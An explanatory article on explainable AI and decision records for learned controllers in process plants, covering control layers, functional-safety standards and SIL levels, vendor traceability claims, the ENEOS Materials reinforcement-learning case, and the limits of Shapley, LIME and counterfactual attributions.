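# Explainable AI and traceable decisions in industrial process control, and whether they meet functional-safety requirements

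## Process control, safety systems and where machine learning is used

Industrial process control is the automatic regulation of temperature, pressure, level and flow in plants such as refineries and chemical works. Functional safety concerns equipment that detects a dangerous condition in such a plant and acts to prevent an accident. For most of their history, both fields have relied on controllers whose rules an engineer wrote and could read. Suppliers now also offer learned controllers, which are trained on data or simulation and either control the process directly or set targets for other controllers. Some suppliers advertise that their AI can trace each decision to its inputs and reasons. Whether such a trace counts as evidence of safety depends on which equipment the AI is part of and what other equipment would act if the AI went wrong.

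### A distillation column and its control loops

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. At the base, a heat exchanger called the reboiler boils the liquid, often with steam. The lighter components rise as vapour through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top cools them back to liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. *Instrumented Protective Systems for Distillation Operations* (2010) explains that the condenser has to remove the large amount of heat the reboiler adds, so a failure can overpressure the vessel. If the cooling water stops while the steam keeps flowing, for example, vapour builds up in the column and the pressure rises.

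In an invented example with round figures, one such column normally runs at a pressure of 5 bar. Once a minute, a learned controller adjusts the steam valve at the reboiler and the reflux valve at the top. A separate high-pressure trip, with its own pressure sensor and shut-off valve in the steam line, cuts off the steam at 7 bar. The arrangement is realistic. ENEOS Materials in Japan has had a learned controller on the valves of a butadiene column since 2022, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa.

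Without the learned controller, an ordinary feedback loop would move the steam valve. A sensor measures the temperature on one of the trays, and an operator enters a target temperature, called the setpoint. The controller computes the difference between the two and moves the valve, which changes the temperature. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats for as long as the plant runs.

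Most controllers in the chemical industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, as Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, point out. A PID controller adds three corrections to the valve's resting position u₀:

u = u₀ + K_P · e + K_I · Σ e Δt + K_D · (de/dt)

Here e is the present error, the sum is the error accumulated over time, and the last term is the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains K. Suppose the steam valve rests at 40% open and the tray has been 2 °C too cold for ten minutes. With K_P at 3% per degree, the first term opens the valve by 2 × 3 = 6 percentage points. With K_I at 0.2% per degree-minute, the second adds 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 4 points. Most chemical loops leave out the third term. Without it, the valve moves to 40 + 6 + 4 = 50%, and anyone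 can check by hand why it did.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with a model of the process and an optimisation. At each step the controller simulates the column some way into the future and searches for the sequence of valve moves that minimises an objective function without breaking a limit. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with the next measurement. An engineer can therefore put a limit such as "pressure below 6 bar" directly into the calculation, whereas in a PID loop they can only allow for it through the tuning. Brandner and Lucia note that performance suffers where the model is wrong, and that a very detailed model may take too long to solve in real time.

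Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, compared model predictive control (MPC) with PID control on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. At the design operating point, MPC did better in all five test scenarios, with a total error of 0.122 mole-fraction minutes (the error in composition multiplied by how long it lasted) against 0.836 for PID. But no single tuning of the MPC did well both there and at other operating points. Weaknesses like this are the usual argument for trying machine learning.

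Plants use these methods in layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes three: an economic layer that chooses production targets every few hours or days, a supervisory layer, usually MPC, that carries them out, and a regulatory layer of PID loops that acts directly on the equipment within seconds. Each layer's output is the setpoint for the one below. Together they form the basic process control system (BPCS). The UK safety regulator, HSE, describes the BPCS as the instruments that provide the normal, everyday control of the process, and plants do not rely on it as their safety system.

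### How a plant controller learns

In supervised learning, engineers collect past cases for which they know the right answer and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs match those answers. The model is often a neural network, a function with very many parameters. For the column, the cases might be sets of tray temperatures, each with a laboratory measurement of product purity. The trained model then estimates purity between laboratory samples. The same procedure can produce a fault detector if the answers are labelled faults, or a controller if they are the moves that an existing PID or MPC controller made.

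Reinforcement learning works from a score and needs no list of right answers. At each time step the policy, which is the function under training, receives the state of the plant and returns an action. It then receives a number called the reward. For the column, the state would be the temperatures, pressures and levels, the action would be the two valve positions, and the reward might fall with every kilogram of steam and every minute of impure product. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

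J = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. Because training maximizes the discounted total, a policy can learn actions that bring a small loss now but a larger gain an hour later.

Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and early trials go badly, so engineers seldom train on the plant itself. Instead, they build a simulator or use stored operating data. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that most industrial controllers always give the same output in the same situation, so stored data contain no evidence about any other output. A new policy is therefore hardest to assess where it differs from the old one. The survey also found a persistent gap between successes in simulation and industrial use.

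Their survey distinguishes statistical safety, where a policy respects a limit on average over many runs, from hard safety, where it respects the limit at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety, both during and after training, but the standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning provide statistical safety. For example, a policy that holds the column at 5 bar in 99 runs and lets it reach 9 bar in the hundredth can satisfy a limit on average pressure and still burst a vessel.

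Papers from 2026 add large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. One of these, Rosenthal's supervisor, receives a description of the column's state every five minutes and returns two composition targets with a written rationale. No engineer wrote a rule such as "if the pressure passes 6 bar, close the steam valve" for any of these components. Their behaviour is spread across their parameters, so anyone who wants to know why a valve moved has to reconstruct the reason.

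### Layers of protection

Plants use several layers of protection because they cannot rely on any controller, whether or not it uses machine learning, to prevent every accident. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the layers in order along a rising curve: normal control, then an alarm and the operator, then an automatic trip, then a mechanical device.

Suppose the cooling water to the example column fails and the pressure rises above 5 bar. The BPCS responds first. Its learned controller partly closes the steam valve, if its training covered anything similar. At 6 bar an alarm sounds in the control room, and the operator has some minutes to act. HSE treats most alarms as aids to ordinary operation. However, under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and response that together cut the risk by more than a factor of ten are part of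 the safety instrumented system and must meet the standard for that system.

At 7 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) closes the shut-off valve in the steam line. An SIS is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Training slides from Purdue University show one pressure transmitter, controller and valve for control, and another transmitter, logic unit and valve for the trip. If the SIS fails too, a spring-loaded relief valve, which uses no electronics, opens at 8 bar and vents the column.

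Not every column has all four layers. The safety consultancy Kenexis writes in *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column* that well-designed columns almost never have an instrumented trip against overpressure, because they are already protected by relief valves that can handle every conceivable cause of overpressure. The example column includes a trip because functional-safety requirements apply to trips in full.

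### Functional safety and its four levels

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs, according to the international definition reproduced by Belliardi (2026) in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) finds the official definitions hard to apply and defines functional safety more narrowly as the safety that active systems achieve when they respond to hazardous situations by electrical, electronic or programmable means. Under this definition, a relief valve and a concrete wall around a tank contribute to safety but not to functional safety.

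Engineers analyse each safety function separately. A safety function is one specified protective action, such as closing the steam valve when column pressure reaches 7 bar. It includes the sensor, the logic and the valve, and a single safety instrumented system (SIS) may perform dozens of these functions. A demand is an event in which the function is needed, such as the loss of cooling water. Engineers call operation low-demand when demands occur less than once a year on average.

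For such a function the basic measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The safety integrity level (SIL) sorts functions into four grades by that figure:

| Level | PFD in low-demand operation | Demands per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
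| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Functions that face more frequent demands, or that operate continuously, are rated on a parallel scale of dangerous failures per hour. The level applies to the whole function, so a controller certified "SIL 3" is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but a bad sensor can still prevent the function from reaching that level.

A shut-off valve's average PFD depends on how often it fails and how often technicians test it. Suppose the valve sticks open unnoticed at a constant rate λ of one failure per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, every τ = 8,760 hours. A fault that arises between two tests will on average last half the interval before the next test finds it. The valve's average PFD is then roughly λτ/2, or 0.0044, which falls in the SIL 2 band before the sensor and logic are included. Testing twice a year halves the valve's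 figure. As Lundteigen remarks, more frequent testing compensates for an unreliable valve but doesn't make it more reliable.

The calculation covers random hardware failures, which result from wear and chance. Systematic failures result from mistakes in specification, design, installation, software or use. For example, an engineer might enter a trip point of 70 bar instead of the specified 7, or the spring on a shut-off valve might be too weak to close it under real conditions. Such a fault has no failure rate. It stays hidden until certain conditions occur, and under those conditions the function fails every time. Adding a second, identical valve would not help, because its spring would also be too weak.

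Lundteigen acknowledges that the PFD omits some types of failure and relies on uncertain data, which is why a SIL sets requirements beyond a PFD target. Higher levels require more rigorous documentation, design methods, software tools and checking, intended to keep systematic faults negligible. The standards also set a minimum level of hardware redundancy, which Lundteigen compares to brake pads on people's trust in their own calculations. In one worked example, a SIL 2 pressure trip on a separator vessel needs a second pressure transmitter whatever the calculated PFD.

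Unlike the computer it runs on, a learned model does not wear out. Its wrong outputs come from gaps in the training data, a badly chosen reward, or a simulator that differed from the plant. These causes are all systematic, and no handbook of failure rates covers them.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) contain the rules. IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and now in its 2010 edition, applies across industries, and manufacturers use it to develop and certify safety equipment. Belliardi reports that a third edition is in preparation. IEC 61511 is the counterpart for the process industries. Plant owners and engineering companies follow it when they assemble an SIS from certified or well-proven parts and then operate it, often for decades. Both standards cover a system's whole life, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning.

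IEC 61508 grew out of a dispute about opaque technology. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on hardwired relays. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recounts, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems because software was harder to understand and verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and people could change it too easily. Industry eventually accepted software for safety, under strict rules for writing, checking and modifying it. Engineers now raise much the same objections to machine learning, although with conventional software they could at least inspect the program.

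### Four places for AI in a plant

Machine learning can be used at four points in the example column, which differ in what the model's output can change. Suppose a model calculates from the tray temperatures that the steam should be reduced by a fifth.

If the model only advises, its result is displayed to the operator, who decides what to do with it, so bad advice can do harm only if the operator accepts it. Much of the published work goes no further than advisory models. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reviews learned fault-diagnosis tools for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. The review found that none of these tools had any authority over setpoints or control loops.

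When the model moves setpoints, it lowers the target of the steam-flow loop, and a PID controller adjusts the valve to meet it. In Alhazmi's own system, a language model can adjust nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four pre-approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. It cannot control a valve directly. Fixed limits apply to every proposal, and a six-hour simulation screens changes to setpoints and loops before they take effect. Language models from three families stabilised the plant after almost every disturbance that had shut it down under reduced control, but they also intervened in upsets that would have passed by themselves. On Rosenthal's simulated column, the language model beat MPC at reaching new targets away from the design point, but its accumulated error when rejecting disturbances was about ten times that of MPC. A model that controls setpoints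 acts more slowly and has a narrower range of action than one that controls valves, but the lower-level loops will still drive the process towards a bad target.

The learned controller in the running example moves valves directly, with no PID loop between its output and the steam. It is still part of the BPCS, and the alarm, the trip and the relief valve remain in place as backup. It counts as part of the BPCS only as long as nobody relies on it to keep the plant safe. Where safety depends on a control function that runs continuously, as in railway signalling, that function itself falls within the scope of functional safety.

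In the remaining position, the model performs the safety function. Its output, rather than a comparison of one pressure reading with the number 7, would decide whether the shut-off valve closes. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expected this only "in rare cases", and Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI there. If the model makes an error in this position, only the relief valve is left to protect the column, whereas an error in any of the other three positions can threaten the column only if the trip also fails to stop it.

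## Decision records: what vendors offer as traceability

When a learned controller moves a valve unexpectedly, engineers want to know what it measured, what it computed and what command reached the valve. A decision record captures this for a single decision by storing the inputs, the model version, the output, the limits in force, the operator's response and any explanation the software produced. Decision traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data and model that produced it and to a stated reason. Suppliers use "traceability" to describe several different products, and their public documents rarely list what a record contains.

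### One decision, field by field

Suppose the flow of cooling water to the example column weakens one afternoon and the pressure climbs. At 14:32 the learned controller cuts the steam. A full record of that decision might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:00, by the clock of the computer that runs the model |
| Sensor readings | Pressure 5.6 bar; tray temperature 97 °C; steam valve 40% open; reflux valve 55% open |
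| Inputs after processing | Smoothed pressure 5.2 bar; other readings unchanged |
| Model | Column policy, version 3.2, with a checksum of its parameter file |
| Model output | Steam valve to 31%; reflux valve to 58% |
| Active limits | No valve may move more than 5 percentage points a minute |
| Command sent | Steam valve to 35%; reflux valve to 58% |
| Operator response | None; controller left in automatic |
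| Explanation | Pressure 70%, tray temperature 20%, valve positions 10% |

The model's output for the steam valve was 31%, but a fixed rule stopped the valve at 35%. An engineer who had only the valve position would think the model had chosen a milder cut than it did. The smoothed pressure in the record shows that the model received 5.2 bar instead of 5.6, which is why the controller reacted so weakly. The checksum, a short code calculated from the parameter file, no longer matches if somebody has changed the file without changing the version number.

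Unlike the rest of the record, the explanation comes from a second calculation, often by separate software, and it can be wrong even when every other entry is right. A record can also be otherwise complete but contain no explanation.

At one decision a minute, the column produces 1,440 records a day. Other controllers are much faster. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a vice president of the Japanese automation supplier Yokogawa, mentions control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023). At that rate, a controller would make 8.64 million decisions a day, and storing a one-kilobyte record of each would take nearly 9 gigabytes. A buyer therefore has reason to ask whether the supplier keeps every record or only a sample.

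Vendors market four things as traceable or explainable AI: logs and data lineage, displays of the inputs that mattered, learned models combined with rules or physics, and explanations written by a language model.

### Logs and data lineage

Logs record what happened at each decision. Data lineage records which data trained the model version, who labelled the data and which tests the model passed.

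The most detailed public design comes from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with eight industrial use cases and 15 partners, including the automation supplier ABB. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, describes a system that registers each model together with its performance and its explainers, the programs that generate explanations. It also stores process data and users' feedback, and monitors the data for changes that might call for retraining. Registering the explainers is sensible because some need their own training and the partners suggest running them as separate services. An updated explainer may explain an old decision differently from the explanation the operator saw.

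Lineage records provide information that a display of important inputs cannot. Staff who inspect circuit boards told the project that they wanted to know what data a model had learned from, who had labelled that data, who had developed the model and when it was last updated.

Siemens lists traceability among the properties of "industrial-grade" AI. For *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), Siemens researchers interviewed 36 people, 21 of them from Siemens. Eleven were data scientists, three safety engineers and two certification engineers. Data scientists were reluctant to take responsibility for models they found hard to test. The interviewees' recommendations included company-wide processes for AI traceability and complete chains of responsibility, so they wanted to trace decisions to people as well as to data. Siemens says it already sells logging and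 monitoring products but doesn't specify what they store.

### Displays of what mattered

An attribution gives each input a share of the output, like the 70% for pressure in the example record. ABB built attributions into a dashboard for operators at the German power company LEAG. When the model flags an anomaly, the dashboard shows which signals contributed most, how the signal would normally have looked, similar past cases and related alarms. Operators rated the list of contributing signals the most useful feature, since it would help a field operator find the fault. They also valued the comparison with normal behaviour, which they otherwise had to work out by hand.

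A second ABB dashboard, for ore processing at the Swedish mining company Boliden, had a more mixed reception. Users differed in how well they understood the band showing the forecast's uncertainty. Some found the curves from past situations confusing when the dashboard drew them over current data. Operators preferred an overview of the sensors to a list of available models.

These trials tested whether people could use the explanations. The EXPLAIN Project deliberately looked beyond technical measures of fidelity and examined users' understanding, trust and decisions. But operators can like a display that misrepresents what the model computed, and the guidebook recommends assessing the model and its explanations separately. Unlike designers, operators often don't think of them as two systems.

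The use cases in the guidebook are forecasting, anomaly detection and image inspection. None of them has a model controlling a valve, and the power-plant operators insisted that the AI only alert them and leave the decision to them. The results are therefore evidence about advisory models, where a person has time to look at a chart before acting.

Siemens found that explanation tools were only partly in use in manufacturing. Some of its data scientists looked only at performance figures and doubted that the tools could handle complex models. Siemens also warns that the tools show which factors led a model to its output but cannot identify causes in the data. For the example column, "pressure 70%" describes the policy's calculation but doesn't reveal that the cooling water had weakened.

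The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, allow plants to use early-warning models that rely on correlation alone, even if engineers cannot explain the cause a model points to. The user and the vendor must agree to this, and other measures must ensure safety.

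The EXPLAIN Project's market review is critical of Seeq and TrendMiner, two suppliers of software for analysing plant data. It concludes that such products favour ease of use and often lack explanation features, and it calls this gap an opportunity for larger industrial firms, such as ABB.

### Rules, physics and written reasons

Honeywell's "Explainable AI" belongs mainly to a different category. In a May 2024 brochure, Honeywell uses the term for combining probabilistic models, such as generative AI, with the deterministic models already built into its products. A knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, is meant to connect the two. For the example column, the graph might record that cooling water feeds the condenser and that the condenser limits how much steam the column can take. AspenTech's hybrid models are similar in that physical equations supply part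 of a prediction and machine learning fitted to plant data supplies the rest.

Combinations like these give engineers a readable explanation of only part of a decision. In the example record, the rule about 5 percentage points a minute fully explains why the command was 35% when the model's output was 31%, but not why the model produced 31%. Similarly, a physical check on a learned model gives a reason to accept or reject a proposal, but does not show how the model's parameters produced it.

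Most of Honeywell's brochure is about the future. The company describes its explainable AI as "being designed" and says the products shown are at various stages of design and release. The brochure doesn't list which fields are recorded or include any test results.

The company has since launched Experion Cognition, an AI extension of its existing control system. According to Industry EMEA's *Honeywell Launches Experion Cognition Platform*, Honeywell demonstrated it live at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In several pilot installations, one of its modules predicted abnormal conditions and alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. This is a claim about prediction, and a warning can be useful without an explanation. To judge the warnings, a plant would also need to know how many were false, and the launch report doesn't include that number.

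Reasons written by a language model are the easiest to read. Rosenthal's experimental supervisor produces a reason with every pair of targets, and Honeywell's brochure lists natural-language queries as a planned feature, drawing on the customer's operating procedures and maintenance manuals. A system of this kind might add to the 14:32 record: "Pressure is rising while cooling-water flow falls. Procedure 14, step 3, calls for less steam." An operator can open procedure 14 and check that step 3 exists and applies. But the citation doesn't show that the procedure influenced the valve command, because a rationale can be sensible and well sourced without describing what the model computed.

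The EXPLAIN Project added plain-language sentences to the power-plant dashboard after its user study and expects them to be valuable. It did little work with large language models, which were less advanced when the project began. It warns that these models can invent content and that users may rely on them too much.

None of these suppliers claims a SIL for its AI or for the explanations. Siemens comes closest, suggesting that explanation tools could become part of functional-safety validation if several independent tools were used alongside traditional methods. Its interviewees disagreed about certification. Some wanted to certify the whole system and others the development process, and one saw no need for a certifier to understand the AI. They also reported that authorities generally reject statistical measures such as accuracy as proof of safety, and that some companies had stopped planned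 product launches as a result. The Japanese guidelines rate AI components on their own scale and state that meeting level 1 on it does not by itself qualify a component for SIL 1.

### The controller at ENEOS Materials

The butadiene controller that Yokogawa supplied to ENEOS Materials shows what a supplier and a plant relied on in practice. Nearly all the published information about it comes from the two companies or from trade outlets that interviewed them.

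The column, in Yokkaichi, separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The column belonged to JSR when the project began in August 2020, and JSR's elastomers business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Rain, snow and sudden temperature changes kept disturbing the balance, and attempts to automate the task with the plant's existing control software had failed.

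Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that learning took around 30 trials, which is very few for reinforcement learning, and attributed the low number to the process knowledge built into the method.

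A March 2021 summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes the early set-up, in which the model used process data such as feed rate and temperature. The developers tested it on a year of data from the real column and restricted its output to a range the equipment could safely tolerate. At that stage, a person decided whether to use each output value.

Yokogawa (2022) lists the questions the team asked before handing over control to the model. They used past data to check whether the model was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked product quality and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the model's instructions. According to Control Global, operators reviewed the proposed valve settings for six months and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The team sent the model back for more training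 if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

The autonomous test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Rule-based limits constrained the model, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the model off. No one had to take over, and all the product met its specification. But plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

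As far as the published accounts show, the operators saw a set of valve values and the ordinary process displays. Yokogawa names the software that provided the operator screen and recorded data, but not the fields it recorded. It lists "explainable operation" among the technology's benefits without describing it, and no account mentions a reason displayed beside a proposed setting. Operators seem to have come to trust the controller mainly by watching it for months, with an off switch and a safety system as backup. Engineers looked for explanations during the review, when they could still change the model. An operator on the phone in January 2022 needed to know whether an unfamiliar move was clever or mistaken, and a log of inputs and outputs would not have settled that.

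Yokogawa's published accounts appear to disagree about whether the plant kept the same control model after the test. The plant shut down for maintenance after the test, and Yokogawa's later customer story reports that a new and more stable version of the model started work in April 2022. But in its announcement of the formal adoption, Yokogawa (2023) counts it as a sign of robustness that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a routine shutdown. Both could be true if the company meant different shutdowns, or if it used "same model" loosely for the same design. A log that recorded the model's version number and checksum with each decision would show whether the model had changed.

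Over the following year the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the controller kept the column stable while using 40% less steam than manual control. Plant staff say the model works within 5% either side of the target level, and they hope to reach 2%. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said in a conference talk, reported by Control Global, that the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

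This is good evidence of control performance but weaker evidence of safety. If failures occur at a constant rate, four years (about 35,000 hours) without one shows with 95% confidence only that they occur less often than about once in 12,000 hours. To reach even SIL 1, a safety function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. ENEOS Materials doesn't claim otherwise. Sakura described the model as "never the only safety barrier", and Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the companies had ensured safety with existing interlocks and other safety functions.

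Tanoguchi added that they had verified the model with reference to the Japanese guidelines. The guidelines come with a template for recording how a company assessed a model, so that it can show the evidence later. Unlike a decision record, which documents one use of the model, the template documents its development and testing. Yokogawa notes that the leading figures on each side of the project had both served on the committee that drew up the guidelines.

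Yokogawa has since used several coordinated AI agents at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, according to Cambia PLC's commercial blog post *Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco Achieve Breakthrough with Autonomous AI Control*. With several agents, a decision record would also have to show which one acted and what the others had just done.

### Replaying a decision

A decision record passes the strictest test if an engineer can use it to replay the decision exactly. For the example column, that means loading version 3.2 of the policy, giving it the stored inputs and getting 31% and 58% again. None of the suppliers promises this in its documents, and exact replay requires more stored data than one might expect.

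Preprocessing is the first obstacle. Suppose the software smooths the pressure by taking 80% of the previous smoothed value and 20% of the new reading:

0.8 × 5.10 + 0.2 × 5.60 = 5.20 bar

The engineer needs the sensor reading, the formula and the earlier value of 5.10 to reproduce the 5.20. The software may then rescale the result, for example by subtracting a typical pressure of 5.0 and dividing by 0.5, which gives 0.4. If a later update changed the typical pressure to 5.1, the policy would receive 0.2 instead of 0.4 for the same 5.20 bar.

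The earlier value of 5.10 is part of the controller's state, which is everything it carries over from one step to the next. The state can also include recent valve moves, an accumulated error or the internal memory of a neural network. If a policy is partly random, or a language model samples its words, the record must also include the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

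Software versions matter because they can change the results of arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A new processor or mathematical library may add numbers in a different order. The difference is far too small to affect a valve position directly, but it can push a result across a threshold and trigger a different rule.

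Differences between clocks cause larger errors. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes Yokogawa's system, in which the model runs on a separate computer that exchanges data with the plant's control system. If the two clocks differ by 40 seconds while the pressure rises by 0.3 bar a minute, an engineer who matches entries by timestamp will pick a pressure that is wrong by 0.2 bar. Storing the values as they arrived at the model is safer than looking them up afterwards in the plant's archive, which may also have discarded small changes to save space.

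An exact replay helps locate a fault. If the policy gives 31% again but the valve went to 20%, the cause lies after the model. If the policy gives 45%, the record is incomplete or somebody has changed the software.

But a replay only runs the same inputs through the same parameters and produces 31% again. It explains that result no better than the original calculation did at 14:32.

It also cannot show that 31% was right. Suppose deposits had partly blocked the line to the pressure sensor, and the true pressure was 6.6 bar when the sensor read 5.6. The replay would match exactly, but the steam cut would still have been too small. The replay would also reproduce the mistake of a policy whose reward gave too little weight to pressure. To find the error, the engineer needs information from outside the record, such as the reading from the trip's separate sensor or a requirement for how fast the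 steam must fall. The record also cannot show what a deeper cut would have done, because it contains only the column's response to the command it got.

Storing a flag with each decision to show when the plant was outside the range covered by training would help engineers see which outputs deserve the most suspicion. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's case summary for a different learned system, developed by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, includes a requirement to indicate this. Such a flag can be wrong too, and the developers aimed to limit how often the system classifies unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

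An engineer can also change one input and run the model again. If the other inputs stay the same and the policy's output for the steam valve is 39% at a smoothed pressure of 5.0 bar and 31% at 5.2 bar, the higher pressure accounts for 8 percentage points of the cut.

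## Attribution: which inputs produced an output, and whether the answer is true of the model

When an engineer changes only the pressure and runs the policy again, the result depends on what the other inputs are at the time. Suppose the software starts from typical values for every reading and then puts in the real readings from 14:32, first one group and then the other:

| Pressure | All other readings | Output for the steam valve |
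|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 41% |
| Real | Typical | 35% |
| Typical | Real | 39% |
| Real | Real | 31% |

The real pressure lowers the output by 6 points if it is entered first (41 to 35) and by 8 points if it is entered last (39 to 31). An attribution has to give pressure a single share of the 10-point cut, and more than one way of choosing that share is defensible.

### Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals

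The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In machine learning the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for typical values, called the baseline. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could go in:

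φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of inputs, and S is each set of inputs that excludes input i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

If all the other readings count as one input, there are only two orders to average. Pressure gets (6 + 8)/2 = 7 points and the other readings get (4 + 2)/2 = 3. These add up to the full 10-point cut, and pressure's 7 points are the 70% in the example record.

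With more inputs, the sum soon becomes too long to compute. Thirty sensors have over a billion possible sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every model. The standard software, SHAP, therefore usually estimates them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's results with exact values and found that they essentially never matched.

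LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works differently. It makes many slightly altered copies of the inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results, usually a weighted sum. The fit minimises

Σ [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² · π(x′) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. For the column, LIME might report that the steam output falls by about 40 points per bar around 5.2 bar. That is a slope, so nobody should expect it to match a share like 70%.

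A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "At a smoothed pressure of 5.0 bar, the steam output would have been 39%." Anyone with the model can check that claim by running the model once. But every decision has many true counterfactuals, and listing them doesn't rank the inputs.

### Two thermometers on one tray

The formula for Shapley values leaves open what to do with the inputs outside S. A very small controller is enough to show how much this matters. Suppose two thermometers sit on the same tray and always agree. T1 and T2 are their readings in degrees above the setpoint, and the controller closes the steam valve by u percentage points:

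u = 2 · T1

The formula ignores T2. Both thermometers now read 5, so the valve closes by 10 points.

One method replaces each missing input independently of the others. If the baseline is 0, changing T1 from 0 to 5 adds 10 points whatever T2 reads, and changing T2 adds nothing, so T1 gets 10 and T2 gets 0. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any weighted sum, this method gives each input its weight times its distance from the baseline, which for T1 is 2 × (5 − 0).

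The other method fills in the missing inputs with the values that normally accompany the known ones. Since the thermometers always agree, a reading of 5 on T2 implies a reading of 5 on T1 and an expected output of 10. Whichever thermometer comes first therefore gets all 10 points and the second gets none, so each averages 5 over the two orders.

The answer also depends on the baseline. If the column ran 3 degrees above its setpoint in the reference data, the first method gives T1 only 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 points. The controller and its output are the same, but the output is now compared with a normal closure of 6 points instead of none.

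| Missing inputs | Baseline | Share of T1 | Share of T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced independently | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Inferred from correlation | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Replaced independently | 3 | 4 | 0 |

If T2 fails and sticks at 0, the valve still closes by 10 points, as an engineer would expect from the first method's zero. The even split wrongly suggests that half the response would disappear. A T1 failure is more dangerous. If T1 sticks at 0, the valve doesn't close, even though T2 still reads correctly, and the column overheats. An engineer who took "5 and 5" to mean that the thermometers back each other up would not expect this.

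The even split instead shows which readings carry information about the tray. If technicians have to remove T1 for good and want to know whether a new controller could run on T2, "5 and 5" is the more useful result. Chen and colleagues defend Shapley values on these grounds. They call the first method "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and they tested each on a suitable task. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they reset applicants' features to average values in order of attributed importance. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the first method's order. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 candidate genes determined the response to a drug, the second method's ranking recovered more of those 40.

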